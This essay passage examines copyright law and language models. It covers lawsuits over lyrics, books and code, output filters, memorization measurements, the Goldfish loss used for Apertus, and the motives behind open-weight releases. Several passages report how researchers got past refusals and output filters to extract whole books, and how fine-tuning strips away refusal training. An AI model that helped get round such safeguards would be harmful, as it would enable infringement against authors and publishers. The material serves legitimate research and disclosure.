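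Good guardrails support a fair use defense because they limit what the public can get from the model. In a 2025 report quoted in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), the U.S. Copyright Office took the view that the third fair use factor weighs less heavily against a developer whose guardrails prevent infringing outputs. On that view, it matters how well Anthropic's guardrails worked and when it introduced them. A filter installed after the suit would do little to excuse earlier outputs. Guardrails also make it harder to argue that only users make the copies, since they show that Anthropic can stop a copy on its own servers.

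At a hearing on October 21, 2026, Lee suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at another hearing on October 30, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue. She had not yet ruled on the motions. The categories also affect how useful a filter is, because software that compares text can catch an exact lyric and perhaps parts of a mash-up, but not a new lyric that competes with the original.

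If all 499 songs qualify for statutory damages, the award would be between about $374,000 and $75 million. The publishers filed a second suit in January 2026, over sheet music and songbooks, and asked for $3 billion. On November 4, a judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei about more than 20,000 songs but let the publishers try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

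### How filters work

The most direct method compares the model's output with an index of protected texts. The developer divides each text into short overlapping sequences and stores them, usually as numerical fingerprints for quick lookup. When an output matches enough consecutive text, the software blocks it, cuts it short or replaces it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to work roughly this way. For novels including *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, Liu and colleagues received empty responses labelled "RECITATION", with the book's title and the position of the match.

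Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of these books in the system that serves the model. This is possible, but Google could run the same check with fingerprints alone, without keeping a readable copy. Either way, the developer needs the text of a work at some point to index it, so the filter can't match books the developer never had.

A filter can also act while the model is generating. Suppose it forbids any sequence of ten tokens that appears in the index. Before adding each token, the software checks whether that token would complete such a sequence. If so, the software excludes it and the decoding rule picks another. The output can then never contain ten matching tokens in a row, but the model may return to the original text after one substituted word. The result can be a whole page of the original with a word changed slightly every line or two, which may still infringe.

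Developers can also train the model to refuse requests for protected text. This needs no index, so it may work for books the developer never listed. It is less predictable than a filter because training makes a refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Unlike a filter, the training changes the weights, so its effect is included when someone downloads the model.

Any matching filter needs a threshold. Mueller and colleagues, whose work Liu's team cites, used 160 characters to test how well models comply with copyright. A filter with that threshold would block an output that shares at least 160 consecutive characters with a protected book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, print an extract from *The Catcher in the Rye* that they obtained from xAI's hosted model Grok 3. Three consecutive sentences in it, about an old teacher who enjoyed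 buying a blanket, have 183 characters in the novel, so the filter would block an exact copy. Grok's version changes "Spencer'd" to "Spencer" and "a big bang" to "a big kick". The longest exact match is now 126 characters, and the three sentences would pass on their own. (The text just before them matches for longer, so the filter would still catch the whole extract.)

A lower threshold would catch these sentences, but it would also block more legitimate quotations and common phrases. No single threshold matches the law, because the law does not define infringement by length. The Munich court protected four lines of "Männer" totaling 15 words, which a 160-character filter would probably have let through. A filter can allow for a few changed words, as Cooper and colleagues do when they measure near-verbatim extraction, but this takes more computation and increases the risk of false matches.

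### Books recovered from hosted models

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the safeguards on four hosted models prevented the extraction of whole books. For the first *Harry Potter* novel, they recovered the following amounts in passages of at least 100 nearly matching words:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
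| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

The team warns against reading these figures as a ranking, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed between models. Gemini and Grok continued the book without any attempt to bypass their safeguards, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers overcame some resistance. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but its 4 percent still amounts to about 3,200 words.

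*Harry Potter* is also an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven books in copyright, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, and most attempts recovered 10 percent or less. They recovered nearly all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from Claude, but no model produced any of a novel published after the models' training. Recovering *Harry Potter* cost about $120 with Claude, far more than the price of a paperback, but only $2.44 with Gemini.

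The plaintiffs in *Bartz* never claimed that Claude had given users infringing copies, but these results suggest that a future plaintiff could bring evidence that a hosted model produces such copies. A court would then have to decide whether a safeguard is adequate if it stops ordinary users but not a determined researcher.

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies their findings in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its app. After the 90 days, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current safeguards. But the models illustrate an advantage of hosting, since a company that learns of a weakness can change its filter or retire the model for everyone at once.

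Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1, as many customers do to adapt a model, and tested them on 81 books by 47 authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o produced no passage longer than 26 words that matched the books. Afterwards, the models reproduced up to 85 or 90 percent of some books that were not in the fine-tuning data, including single passages of more than 460 words.

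The percentages make the copying look worse than it is, because they count every match of at least five words and combine 100 attempts per excerpt. More than three quarters of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten words, which are too short to substitute for a novel. The evidence is much stronger for a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

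The team also tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published as both a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. By the same five-word measure, the base model reproduced up to 92 percent of a book. The instruction-trained version reproduced between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, and fine-tuning raised this to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. Liu and colleagues conclude that alignment hides memorization without removing it. The increase after fine-tuning is good evidence for this, since the fine-tuning data did not contain the test books.

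Gemini's results were lower for some books because its output filter kept blocking the text. Fine-tuning had changed the model's behavior, but Google still controlled what left its servers. A filter outside the weights can therefore keep working after a customer has trained away the model's refusals, as long as the developer hosts the model.

Liu's team, which includes the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, compares these safeguards with the security of Google Books. The court in that case found Google's protection of its scanned books impressive and the plaintiffs' fear of hackers hypothetical, but it accepted that poor security could outweigh a transformative purpose. Liu's team adds that developers may have to keep improving their safeguards as attacks improve. A hosting company can do that, but an open-weight developer might face a standard that keeps rising after it can no longer respond.

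### Filters, downloads and indemnities

A developer can publish an output filter with its weights, and a careful company may well install it. But the weights work without the filter, so someone who wants to extract a memorized novel can leave it out. If the developer made the filter a condition of the license, it could bring a contract claim against any violators it discovered.

This difference also explains why hosting companies that promise to cover copyright claims against their customers usually require those customers to keep the filters on. The host can see whether a customer has switched the filter off, and, as Reed Smith notes, it can update the filter centrally. If it made the same promise to everyone who downloaded its weights, it would be covering claims over outputs it couldn't see or block.

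A business worried about copyright may therefore prefer a hosted model even if an open-weight model is just as good and costs less to run. The advantage comes from hosting, not from secret weights, so a cloud company could run an open-weight model behind its own filter and offer a similar indemnity. It might charge more for the indemnity than the original developer would, because it knows less about the training data and would find the risk harder to estimate.

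### Computer code after Doe v GitHub

Developers of coding models faced another kind of claim. Open-source licenses let anyone reuse a program but usually require them to keep the author's name and the license notice. Models can generate similar code without either. A group of anonymous programmers sued over this under section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits intentionally removing such copyright management information.

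Under the Act, the claim carried damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, while ordinary statutory damages are limited to one award per work. If every output without a notice had been a violation, the maker of a popular coding assistant could have owed very large damages over a single program.

On September 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in *Doe v. GitHub*. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) welcomes the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had filed a brief opposing the programmers. The ruling makes it much harder to sue a developer in California, where many AI companies are based, just because its model writes code that resembles someone's program and lacks the notice. Programmers can still claim ordinary infringement if the model reproduces their protected code, so a filter that catches exact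 matches remains useful.

The decision helps all developers, but it may matter more to those who publish their weights. A hosting company could search for matching code and attach the missing notice, while an open-weight developer cannot do this for outputs that other people generate. Anthropic cited the decision one day later in its case with the music publishers, since they also accuse it of removing copyright information. The publishers might answer that Claude reproduced actual lyrics, whereas the programmers complained about similar code.

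### What the EU Code asks of open releases

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, directly addresses output safeguards. The code is voluntary and helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its copyright chapter commit to adopting a copyright policy, respecting opt-outs when they collect text from the web, and giving copyright owners a contact for complaints.

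They also commit to using appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training data in an infringing way, and to prohibiting infringing uses in their terms. For models under free and open-source licenses, the chapter replaces this prohibition with a warning in the documentation, because banning certain uses could conflict with such a license.

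The warning is easy to provide, but the chapter contains no similar exception to the commitment to technical safeguards, which applies whether developers build the model into their own products or supply it to others. The word "proportionate" may allow for an open-weight developer having fewer options, but the chapter does not specify how much less such a developer could do and still comply. Following the Code also does not protect a developer from an infringement claim under national law, such as GEMA's.

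For downloaded copies of the model, the developer has to meet the commitment mainly through the weights, either by training the model to refuse to reproduce protected text or by preventing it from memorizing that text. Liu and colleagues' results for Llama suggest that a customer who fine-tunes the model may undo the refusal training.

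## Apertus: reducing memorization before release

A developer that publishes its model can't make downloaders run an output filter, so it has to reduce memorization in the weights before release. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich tried this with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre when they built Apertus, a language model they released in September 2025. They published the weights, the training code and the scripts that rebuild the training data, so outsiders can check much of their work. The larger of the two versions has 70 billion parameters, the same number as the Llama model that can generate nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel.

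### Opt-outs and licenses

A website can use a file called robots.txt to specify which pages crawlers may collect. Datasets that respect these files usually apply the rules in force on the day of the crawl, so a newspaper that blocked AI companies in 2024 may still find its 2019 articles in the data. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied opt-outs retroactively in *Apertus*. They checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the domains that supplied the most text, up to a million in English and a million in other languages. If a site blocked any of about a dozen AI crawlers, they removed its blocked content from every crawl since 2013. This removed about 8 percent of their English tokens and 4 percent of the rest.

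The rule still leaves much copyrighted text in the data. The team treated sites without an available robots.txt file as usable, even though most people who write for the web have never licensed their work. The website also controls the file, so a novelist can't use it to exclude excerpts that readers have posted on other sites.

The team was stricter with computer code and with the example conversations that turn a base model into a chatbot. For the conversations, it accepted only licenses that allow redistribution and commercial use. When it tested this filter on the 8-billion-parameter version, the average score on 13 benchmarks fell by 6 or 7 percent, though a few scores rose. The score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 54 to 39 percent, or from 51 to 25 percent under stricter scoring.

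Some developers go further and train only on text that is openly licensed or in the public domain. In 2025, Kandpal and colleagues released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, and used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma. They performed about as well as the first two generations of Llama at the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computation. Those Llama models dated from 2023, however, and newer models of that size were trained on far more text. Comma used one or two trillion tokens, while Apertus used 15 trillion.

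A model trained on openly licensed text can memorize it too. The license permits the developer to copy the text, but many open licenses require a credit to the author, which a regurgitated passage will probably lack. People also post works under licenses they had no right to grant. The Apertus team found a few such invalid licenses in its sources and excluded the material.

### Removing repeated text

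Models tend to memorize text they see many times, and web data contains a lot of repetition. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence about wedding designs appears more than 61,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. The paper introduces two methods for removing duplicates.

The exact method joins the dataset into one long string and sorts every position alphabetically by the text that starts there. Identical passages end up next to each other in the sorted list, so the software can find them all in a single pass. It removes a repeated passage if at least 50 tokens match. The method misses pages that differ in a few words, such as two advertisements for flights that name different airports.

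The other method looks for these near-duplicates. It breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five tokens and compares the resulting sets, A and B, by their Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index is the number of sequences the documents share divided by the number that appear in either. Two pages with 100 sequences each, 90 of them shared, have an index of 90/110, or about 0.82. Nobody could compare every pair among hundreds of millions of pages this way, so the software reduces each page to a short numerical signature, finds pairs with similar signatures, and checks only those pairs closely. Models trained on the deduplicated data produced memorized text about a tenth as often and predicted new text just as well.

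In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured what drives memorization. They prompted models from the GPT-Neo family with the beginnings of passages from their training data and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. On a sample weighted toward repeated passages, a model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of them. The share also rose steadily with the number of repetitions. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced 33 percent of the passages when given 50-token prompts and 65 percent when given 450-token prompts. In a separate comparison, deduplication lowered the share of memorized passages from 3.6 to 1.2 percent, but it helped less with text repeated very often, probably because the software missed some near-copies.

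These findings are several years old and come from models that are small by current standards. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that a model can store at most about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, however much data it is trained on. The experiments used small models and artificial text. If the rate held for a model with 70 billion parameters, the limit would be around 30 gigabytes, which is a tiny part of a modern training set but enough for tens of thousands of novels. A developer therefore can't rely on a large training set to keep famous books out of the weights.

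Deduplication doesn't keep them out reliably either. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) lists several major datasets whose makers removed near-duplicates only by comparing whole documents. This does little to remove a page of a novel quoted in a thousand blog posts, because the rest of each post is different. An exact search finds the quotation only if 50 tokens in a row are identical. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also cites evidence that models can complete passages verbatim even when those passages never appeared verbatim in their training data. Models trained on deduplicated data still memorize a lot of text. For *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), researchers drew 20,000 memorized sequences from each of two such models, but this is weak evidence about novels because many sequences of this sort are software licenses and other boilerplate.

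### The Goldfish loss

The Apertus team also changed the training itself. During training, a program computes a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next tokens low probabilities, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The ordinary loss counts every token. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed leaving some out:

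L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if the program masks it (leaves it out). |G| is the number of tokens that count.

Suppose the training data contains the sentence "The lighthouse keeper kept seven geese in the pantry", and the program masks "seven". The model still processes the whole sentence, and training still makes "geese" more likely after "The lighthouse keeper kept seven". But training doesn't make "seven" more likely after "The lighthouse keeper kept". If someone later prompts the model with those four words, it predicts the next word from its general knowledge of English and may well produce "a" or "the". "The lighthouse keeper kept a" never occurred in the training data, so the model is then much less likely to mention the geese and the pantry. One wrong token can make all the text after it differ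 from the original, as happened when researchers tried to extract *Sandman Slim* from Llama.

Masking has a larger effect on longer passages. Hans and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns each token of a memorized text a probability of 0.999, and so reproduces 256 tokens without a mistake about 77 percent of the time. If the program masked a third of those tokens, and the model predicts each masked token correctly with a probability of 0.95, the chance falls to about 1 percent. For 16 tokens, it falls only from 98 to 75 percent.

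The program has to mask the same token every time the sentence appears. If it chose at random, the model would learn "seven" from another appearance of the sentence. The program therefore decides whether to mask a token by a calculation on the tokens just before it, which gives the same answer whenever those tokens are the same.

To test the method under extreme conditions, Hans and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model for 100 passes over the same 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of them word for word with the ordinary loss and none with a quarter of the tokens masked, although its output still resembled the articles more than the output of a model that had never seen them. Masking a quarter of the tokens also means training on a third more text to learn from the same number of tokens.

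Larger models seem to respond similarly. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that when researchers masked half of the tokens, exact recall of repeated Wikipedia articles fell to about the level of unseen articles in models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Recall still rose slightly in the largest model, probably because it had memorized some of the masked tokens in earlier training without the Goldfish loss. A developer who builds on someone else's weights would have the same problem.

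### What Apertus memorized

Apertus uses a much lighter version that masks only 2 percent of tokens, with the 50 tokens before each one determining whether it is masked. The team settled on this after experiments with smaller models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that in those experiments, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters reproduced most test passages almost completely after seeing them 128 times, while the Goldfish model reproduced far less. The Goldfish model also did as well or better on most benchmarks.

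To measure memorization in Apertus, the team inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly public-domain books, into the training data between 1 and 128 times each. It then prompted the finished models with up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens they generated with the original. Rouge-L scores measured the share of the original's tokens that also appeared in the output in the same order, with gaps allowed. Apertus scored about 0.18 regardless of how often a passage appeared in the training data, the same as for passages that weren't in it. The longest exact match was typically about 1 percent of the passage.

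This is a good result for a model of that size, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the Goldfish loss, because the team did not train a second 70-billion-parameter model with the ordinary loss. The 128 repetitions were also spread over trillions of tokens in Apertus's training, compared with only 83 billion for the smaller models, so Apertus might have forgotten more even with the ordinary loss. Because the team compared generated text, the test would not detect a passage that the model produces once in ten thousand attempts. Cooper and colleagues' method of reading probabilities from the weights could find such passages.

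Masking 2 percent of tokens leaves many short passages untouched. If each token is masked independently, a 50-token passage has about a 36 percent chance of containing no masked tokens, and a 25-token passage has about a 60 percent chance. The four lines of "Männer" that the Munich court protected have only 15 words.

Any loss of ability from reducing memorization is also hard to isolate. The table gives percentage scores for the base version of Apertus and three open-weight models of similar age.

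| Model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 83.3 |

Apertus performs about as well as Llama on general language tasks but scores lower on tests of factual knowledge. The excluded websites may account for some of the gap, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues also suspect that they set the learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step changes the weights, too low for the larger version. About 40 percent of their data was in languages other than English, and Apertus does better on some multilingual tests than on the factual ones.

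### The passages that survive

Apertus reproduced at least 70 percent of the tokens in the right order (a Rouge-L score of 0.7 or more) for 22 of 10,672 planted passages. All 22 came from famous works that also appear all over the web, including Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. The copies differ in small ways, such as where the lines break. One different token among the preceding 50 can change which token the program masks, so the model can learn from one copy a token that was masked in another. Standardizing spaces and punctuation before choosing the mask, as Hans and colleagues had recommended, might have prevented some of these failures.

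These 22 passages are harmless because anyone may copy Shakespeare. But famous novels and songs still in copyright also circulate in many slightly different versions, and their owners are the most likely to sue. Lyrics are a particular problem because each website puts its own text in front of a song, so the program may mask different tokens in the first 50 tokens of the lyrics on every site.

Near-verbatim recall may survive as well. If a model misses one token in fifty and then returns to the original, few judges would consider the result a new work. The Rouge-L scores suggest that this rarely happened with the planted passages, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can search for it for as long as they like. Hans and colleagues tried beam search, which can get past a missing token. A model with a third of its tokens masked resisted, but models with fewer masked tokens reproduced more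 text. Apertus masks far fewer tokens than any of their models that resisted well.

The Goldfish loss also does little to hide which works a developer used. In one test by Hans and colleagues, software still identified more than 60 percent of the training articles while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand unseen articles. An author might therefore be able to prove copying during training even if they can't find a copy in the weights.

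A developer that finds a memorized novel after training can try "unlearning", adjusting the weights to remove particular material. Hernández-Cano and colleagues decided against relying on it because the developer has to know which passages to remove, treat them case by case, and accept that the changes may damage other abilities. They are equally skeptical of training a model to refuse, since researchers have recovered thousands of training examples from GPT-4 and Llama 2 by fine-tuning the models on a small dataset. Hans and colleagues would use unlearning only for final touch-ups, after better training has prevented most memorization.

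### Whether the law rewards prevention

The law professor Matthew Sag proposed several of these measures as best practices in 2023. Sag recommended that developers remove duplicates, consider whether a model is too large for its training data, use human feedback to discourage copying, and keep records of the works they use. Sag preferred changes to the model over output filters because filters need continued supervision, and the leak of the first Llama model had shown that a developer can lose control of its weights. Sag also thought that a model likely to infringe in a material way should not be left unsupervised, which would rule out publishing it.

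Sag did not want developers to use only public-domain and openly licensed works. A model trained only on those works would reflect little of the culture of the past ninety years and an unrepresentative set of authors. The Comma models show that this approach can produce a usable model, but that doesn't resolve the objection about culture.

Sag also suggested that American courts might count good practice toward fair use, because they considered Google's security measures in the Google Books case. *Kadrey* gives this some support, since Meta's mitigations helped it win. But no court has held, and no statute provides, that a developer who deduplicates its data or uses a technique like the Goldfish loss is protected if its model memorizes a novel anyway.

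Copyright liability may depend on whether efforts to reduce memorization succeed. If American courts adopt the test that Lemley and Cooper expect, a model will count as containing a copy of a work only if people can extract the work without much trouble. Each novel that a developer makes too hard to extract would then mean one fewer possible award of damages. Evidence of serious efforts would also help the developer argue that any remaining infringement was not willful. The Munich court's approach also depends on whether the work is in the weights, and good intentions would not prevent an injunction there. In England, preventing memorization would help developers much less if Getty wins its appeal.

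The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to giving developers credit for trying to reduce memorization, because the Goldfish loss seems to be the kind of safeguard an open-weight developer can offer under the Code. But the Code would not protect the developer from a claim like GEMA's.

Hosting companies also benefit from these measures, and they can still filter outputs if the measures fail. A publisher of weights has to prevent memorization before release, because the Goldfish loss can't be added to a finished model without retraining it, and a corrected version doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded. This should make publishers willing to do more to prevent it, for example by masking far more than 2 percent of the tokens in novels and lyrics. Hans and colleagues suggest using the method only on such high-risk sources, which would leave the rest of the training data as useful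 as before.

The Apertus team also released the scripts that rebuild its training data, a legal risk that most publishers of weights avoid. Authors can use the scripts to check whether the data includes their books, without running an extraction test. A developer worried mainly about lawsuits would use Goldfish loss, as the team did, but keep its training data secret.

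## What developers released, and whether copyright explains it

Publishing a model's weights exposes a developer to legal risks that hosting the model does not, though it also avoids a few risks that come with hosting. The table compares the two approaches for the same model.

| Ground of exposure | Open release compared with hosting | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training copies | Equal | The developer makes them before it decides |
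| Weights as copies | Higher | Every download makes another copy |
| Outputs | Lower | Other people's machines generate them |
| Users' acts | Slightly lower | *Cox* protects both, but a publisher has less control and profit |
| Proof | Higher | Anyone can measure what the weights memorized |
| Remedies | Equal | One American statutory award per work, however many downloads |
| Repair after release | Higher | Nobody can recall or filter downloaded copies |

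If weights are copies of the works they memorize, the second row matters most, because the developer's own upload may infringe. If they are not, publishing weights in the United States may be slightly safer than hosting the model. Germany has not settled whether the developer of a downloaded model answers for its outputs. In England, a win for Getty would expose developers who publish weights to claims over pictures their models never memorized. The remedies are also less equal in practice, since a jury may award more for worldwide distribution and a destruction order would hurt a hosting company more.

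The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court and the English High Court both accept that a file on a remote server can be an infringing copy. In *GEMA*, *Getty* and *Kadrey*, much depended on what the claimant could show about particular works. GEMA got the lyrics out of the model by asking simple questions, Getty did not allege memorization, and the authors suing Meta could extract no more than about 50 words of their books.

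Courts disagree about how to describe weights and about fair use. The Munich judges found memorized songs in the weights, while the English judge found only learned patterns. Two California judges held that training on books was fair use. The Munich court, applying American law, rejected Suno's fair use defense, and an American appeals court rejected Ross's. No court has yet ruled in a case where a claimant proved that published weights contain a work.

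If this exposure drove release decisions, developers facing lawsuits should publish less than others, and large releases should have become rarer after the first Munich judgment in November 2025. The public record allows only a rough test of this. A company that knew its model had memorized a novel would have good reason not to say so, since an admission could help prove willful infringement. The best-known developers are rich or well funded, and a small company that dropped a release on its lawyer's advice would probably leave no public record of it.

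### Meta's changes of policy

The first plaintiffs in *Kadrey*, all authors, sued Meta on July 7, 2023, and Meta released Llama 2 eleven days later. It released Llama 3 and 3.1 in 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, all before the judge ruled on fair use. Llama 3.1 70B, which can generate nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel, came out a year into the case.

Competition was one of Meta's stated reasons for releasing weights. In a March 2024 submission to the US government, Meta (2024) argued that the country would benefit if developers around the world built on American technology. It also said it was "not dogmatic" about openness. Giving models away put less of Meta's revenue at risk than it would have for OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their models. In its annual report for 2024, Meta told investors that substantially all its revenue came from advertising.

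The annual report includes intellectual property infringement in a long list of generative AI risks, alongside misinformation, discrimination, defamation and export controls. The list covers developing and deploying AI in general, and companies routinely include such lists, so it offers little evidence about why Meta published Llama.

Meta won *Kadrey* in June 2025. The next month, according to Fortune (2025), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company might need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of advanced AI. In December, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Meta might keep its next model closed and sell access to it. Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark when it launched the model in 2026, citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against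 'Closed' AI*.

Meta therefore published freely while the authors' case was undecided and became more cautious soon after winning it, which is the opposite of what the prediction implies. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement and the first Munich judgment may have added to the caution, but they came later in 2025 and so can't explain what Zuckerberg wrote in July.

In August 2026, Meta changed course again. It released a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised the weights of a larger one. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again as Zuckerberg media blitz* (2026) connects the decision to Chinese open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which were catching up with the American leaders. Zuckerberg's essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, justifies the decision on the grounds that nobody should control advanced AI alone and that more people can find and fix security weaknesses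 in widely used open systems.

Meta published the larger model, Muse Spark Open, in October. By then, the Munich court had ruled against OpenAI and Suno, and Meta (2026) had recently filed its answer to another copyright suit over Llama, brought by Entrepreneur Media. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta wants everyone to have access to the best models and that open weights help safety research. It also describes extra safety training but does not mention copyright.

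Meta still keeps its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, referred to security and performance (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). Meta has also given an independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for its releases (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). Revenue and safety explain the partial closing well, and competition explains the reopening. Copyright may have affected how Meta trained these models, but it does little to explain the timing of its releases.

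### Stability AI and OpenAI under suit

Stability AI also kept releasing model weights while it was in court. Getty and a group of artists sued the company in January 2023 over models it had trained on images from the web. It released the weights of Stable Diffusion XL that July and of two more versions of Stable Diffusion in 2024.

The best evidence for copyright's influence is an internal email from February 2023 in which a Stability employee cited replicated artworks as a reason not to release the company's new models. The employee cited other problems too, so copying may not have been decisive, and Stability released a new model five months later. It also let artists keep their pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. The company seems to have responded to the dispute by changing its training data while continuing to release models.

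In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It had hosted all its main language models since GPT-2 rather than releasing their weights. At the time of the release, the *New York Times* had been suing OpenAI for more than a year and a half. OpenAI said the models would widen access to AI, especially for people and organizations with few resources, and that the world should be able to build on open models made in the United States.

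A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had delayed the release for more safety tests, saying that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. A novel memorized in those weights can't be pulled back either, but OpenAI's published tests of what a malicious user could make the models do covered biology and cybersecurity, not the recovery of books.

OpenAI published only versions that it had trained to reason and follow instructions, and withheld the base models. Base models reproduce training text more readily, so withholding them may have reduced OpenAI's copyright exposure, though it also makes misuse harder. It offered little protection, because within weeks the researcher Jack Morris fine-tuned the smaller model to behave more like a base model and recovered verbatim passages from three of the six books he tried.

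### Kimi K3, Large 4 and Ergo

Three large models came out in the second half of 2026, when developers could already read at least the first Munich judgment. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27. The French company Mistral released Large 4 in late October, and Amazon released Ergo on December 1. Each has at least a trillion parameters.

Mistral is the hardest test of the prediction. A court in Munich can easily reach a French company, and Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centers, so it could not argue that it had made the copies outside Europe. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral planned to hold back the weights for about three weeks while developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities tested the model. Security concerns most naturally explain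 that choice of testers.

When it announced the weights, Mistral emphasized that customers can own, customize and control their AI. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pitch to businesses that worry about losing access to closed models. Mistral competes with richer American rivals by offering customers independence, and it would have little left to sell if it kept its weights private. It also advertises the model's "clear lineage", which may reassure customers worried about the model's origins but is not a list of the works it was trained on.

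Amazon has more money to lose in a lawsuit than almost any other developer, and before Ergo it had never released an open-weight model of its own. Amazon (2026) says customers asked for open weights to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. Revenue is a plausible motive too. According to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), Amazon optimized Ergo for its own chips, so a free model may bring customers to its cloud service. Amazon also wrote its own license for Ergo, which KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) calls generous but not open source.

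A few days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026) reported that the US government was investigating whether the company had improperly used the outputs of an Anthropic model and trained on restricted Nvidia chips. The reported investigation did not concern books, but publishing the weights under those conditions suggests that Moonshot has a high tolerance for legal risk in the United States. The release also gave Moonshot users it might otherwise have lost, since a foreign company that distrusts a Chinese host can run the model on its own servers.

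The companies may have considered copyright before these releases. They may have removed duplicates from their data, tested whether the models reproduced famous novels, or decided to wait for the appeals in Munich. But the legal risk did not outweigh the benefits of publishing. That is understandable for a large company, because even at the highest American rate, statutory damages for a few dozen memorized novels are small next to the cost of building a model of this size.

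Some companies that host their best models also support open release. Caixin (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI and Google joined an open letter supporting open models, led by Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, while Anthropic declined to sign. Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence for any one explanation, because the company had agreed to the $1.5 billion copyright settlement but also sells access to its models and has long argued for caution on safety grounds.

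### Why music is different

Developers of music models have been much more open about linking memorization to decisions about release. In January 2023, Google researchers published a paper about MusicLM, which generates music from written descriptions. They compared its outputs with the training data and found approximate matches for about 1 percent of the examples. They mentioned the risk of misappropriating creative work and said they had no plans to release the model. Google let the public try MusicLM a few months later, but only as a hosted service.

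In 2022, Harmonai, a music group backed by Stability AI, said it had trained its model Dance Diffusion on copyright-free and donated recordings because such models are prone to memorization, and releasing one trained on copyrighted music could lead to legal problems. Stability later published the weights of Stable Audio Open, which it had trained on recordings under Creative Commons licenses, but offered its stronger music model, trained on a licensed commercial catalog, as a hosted service.

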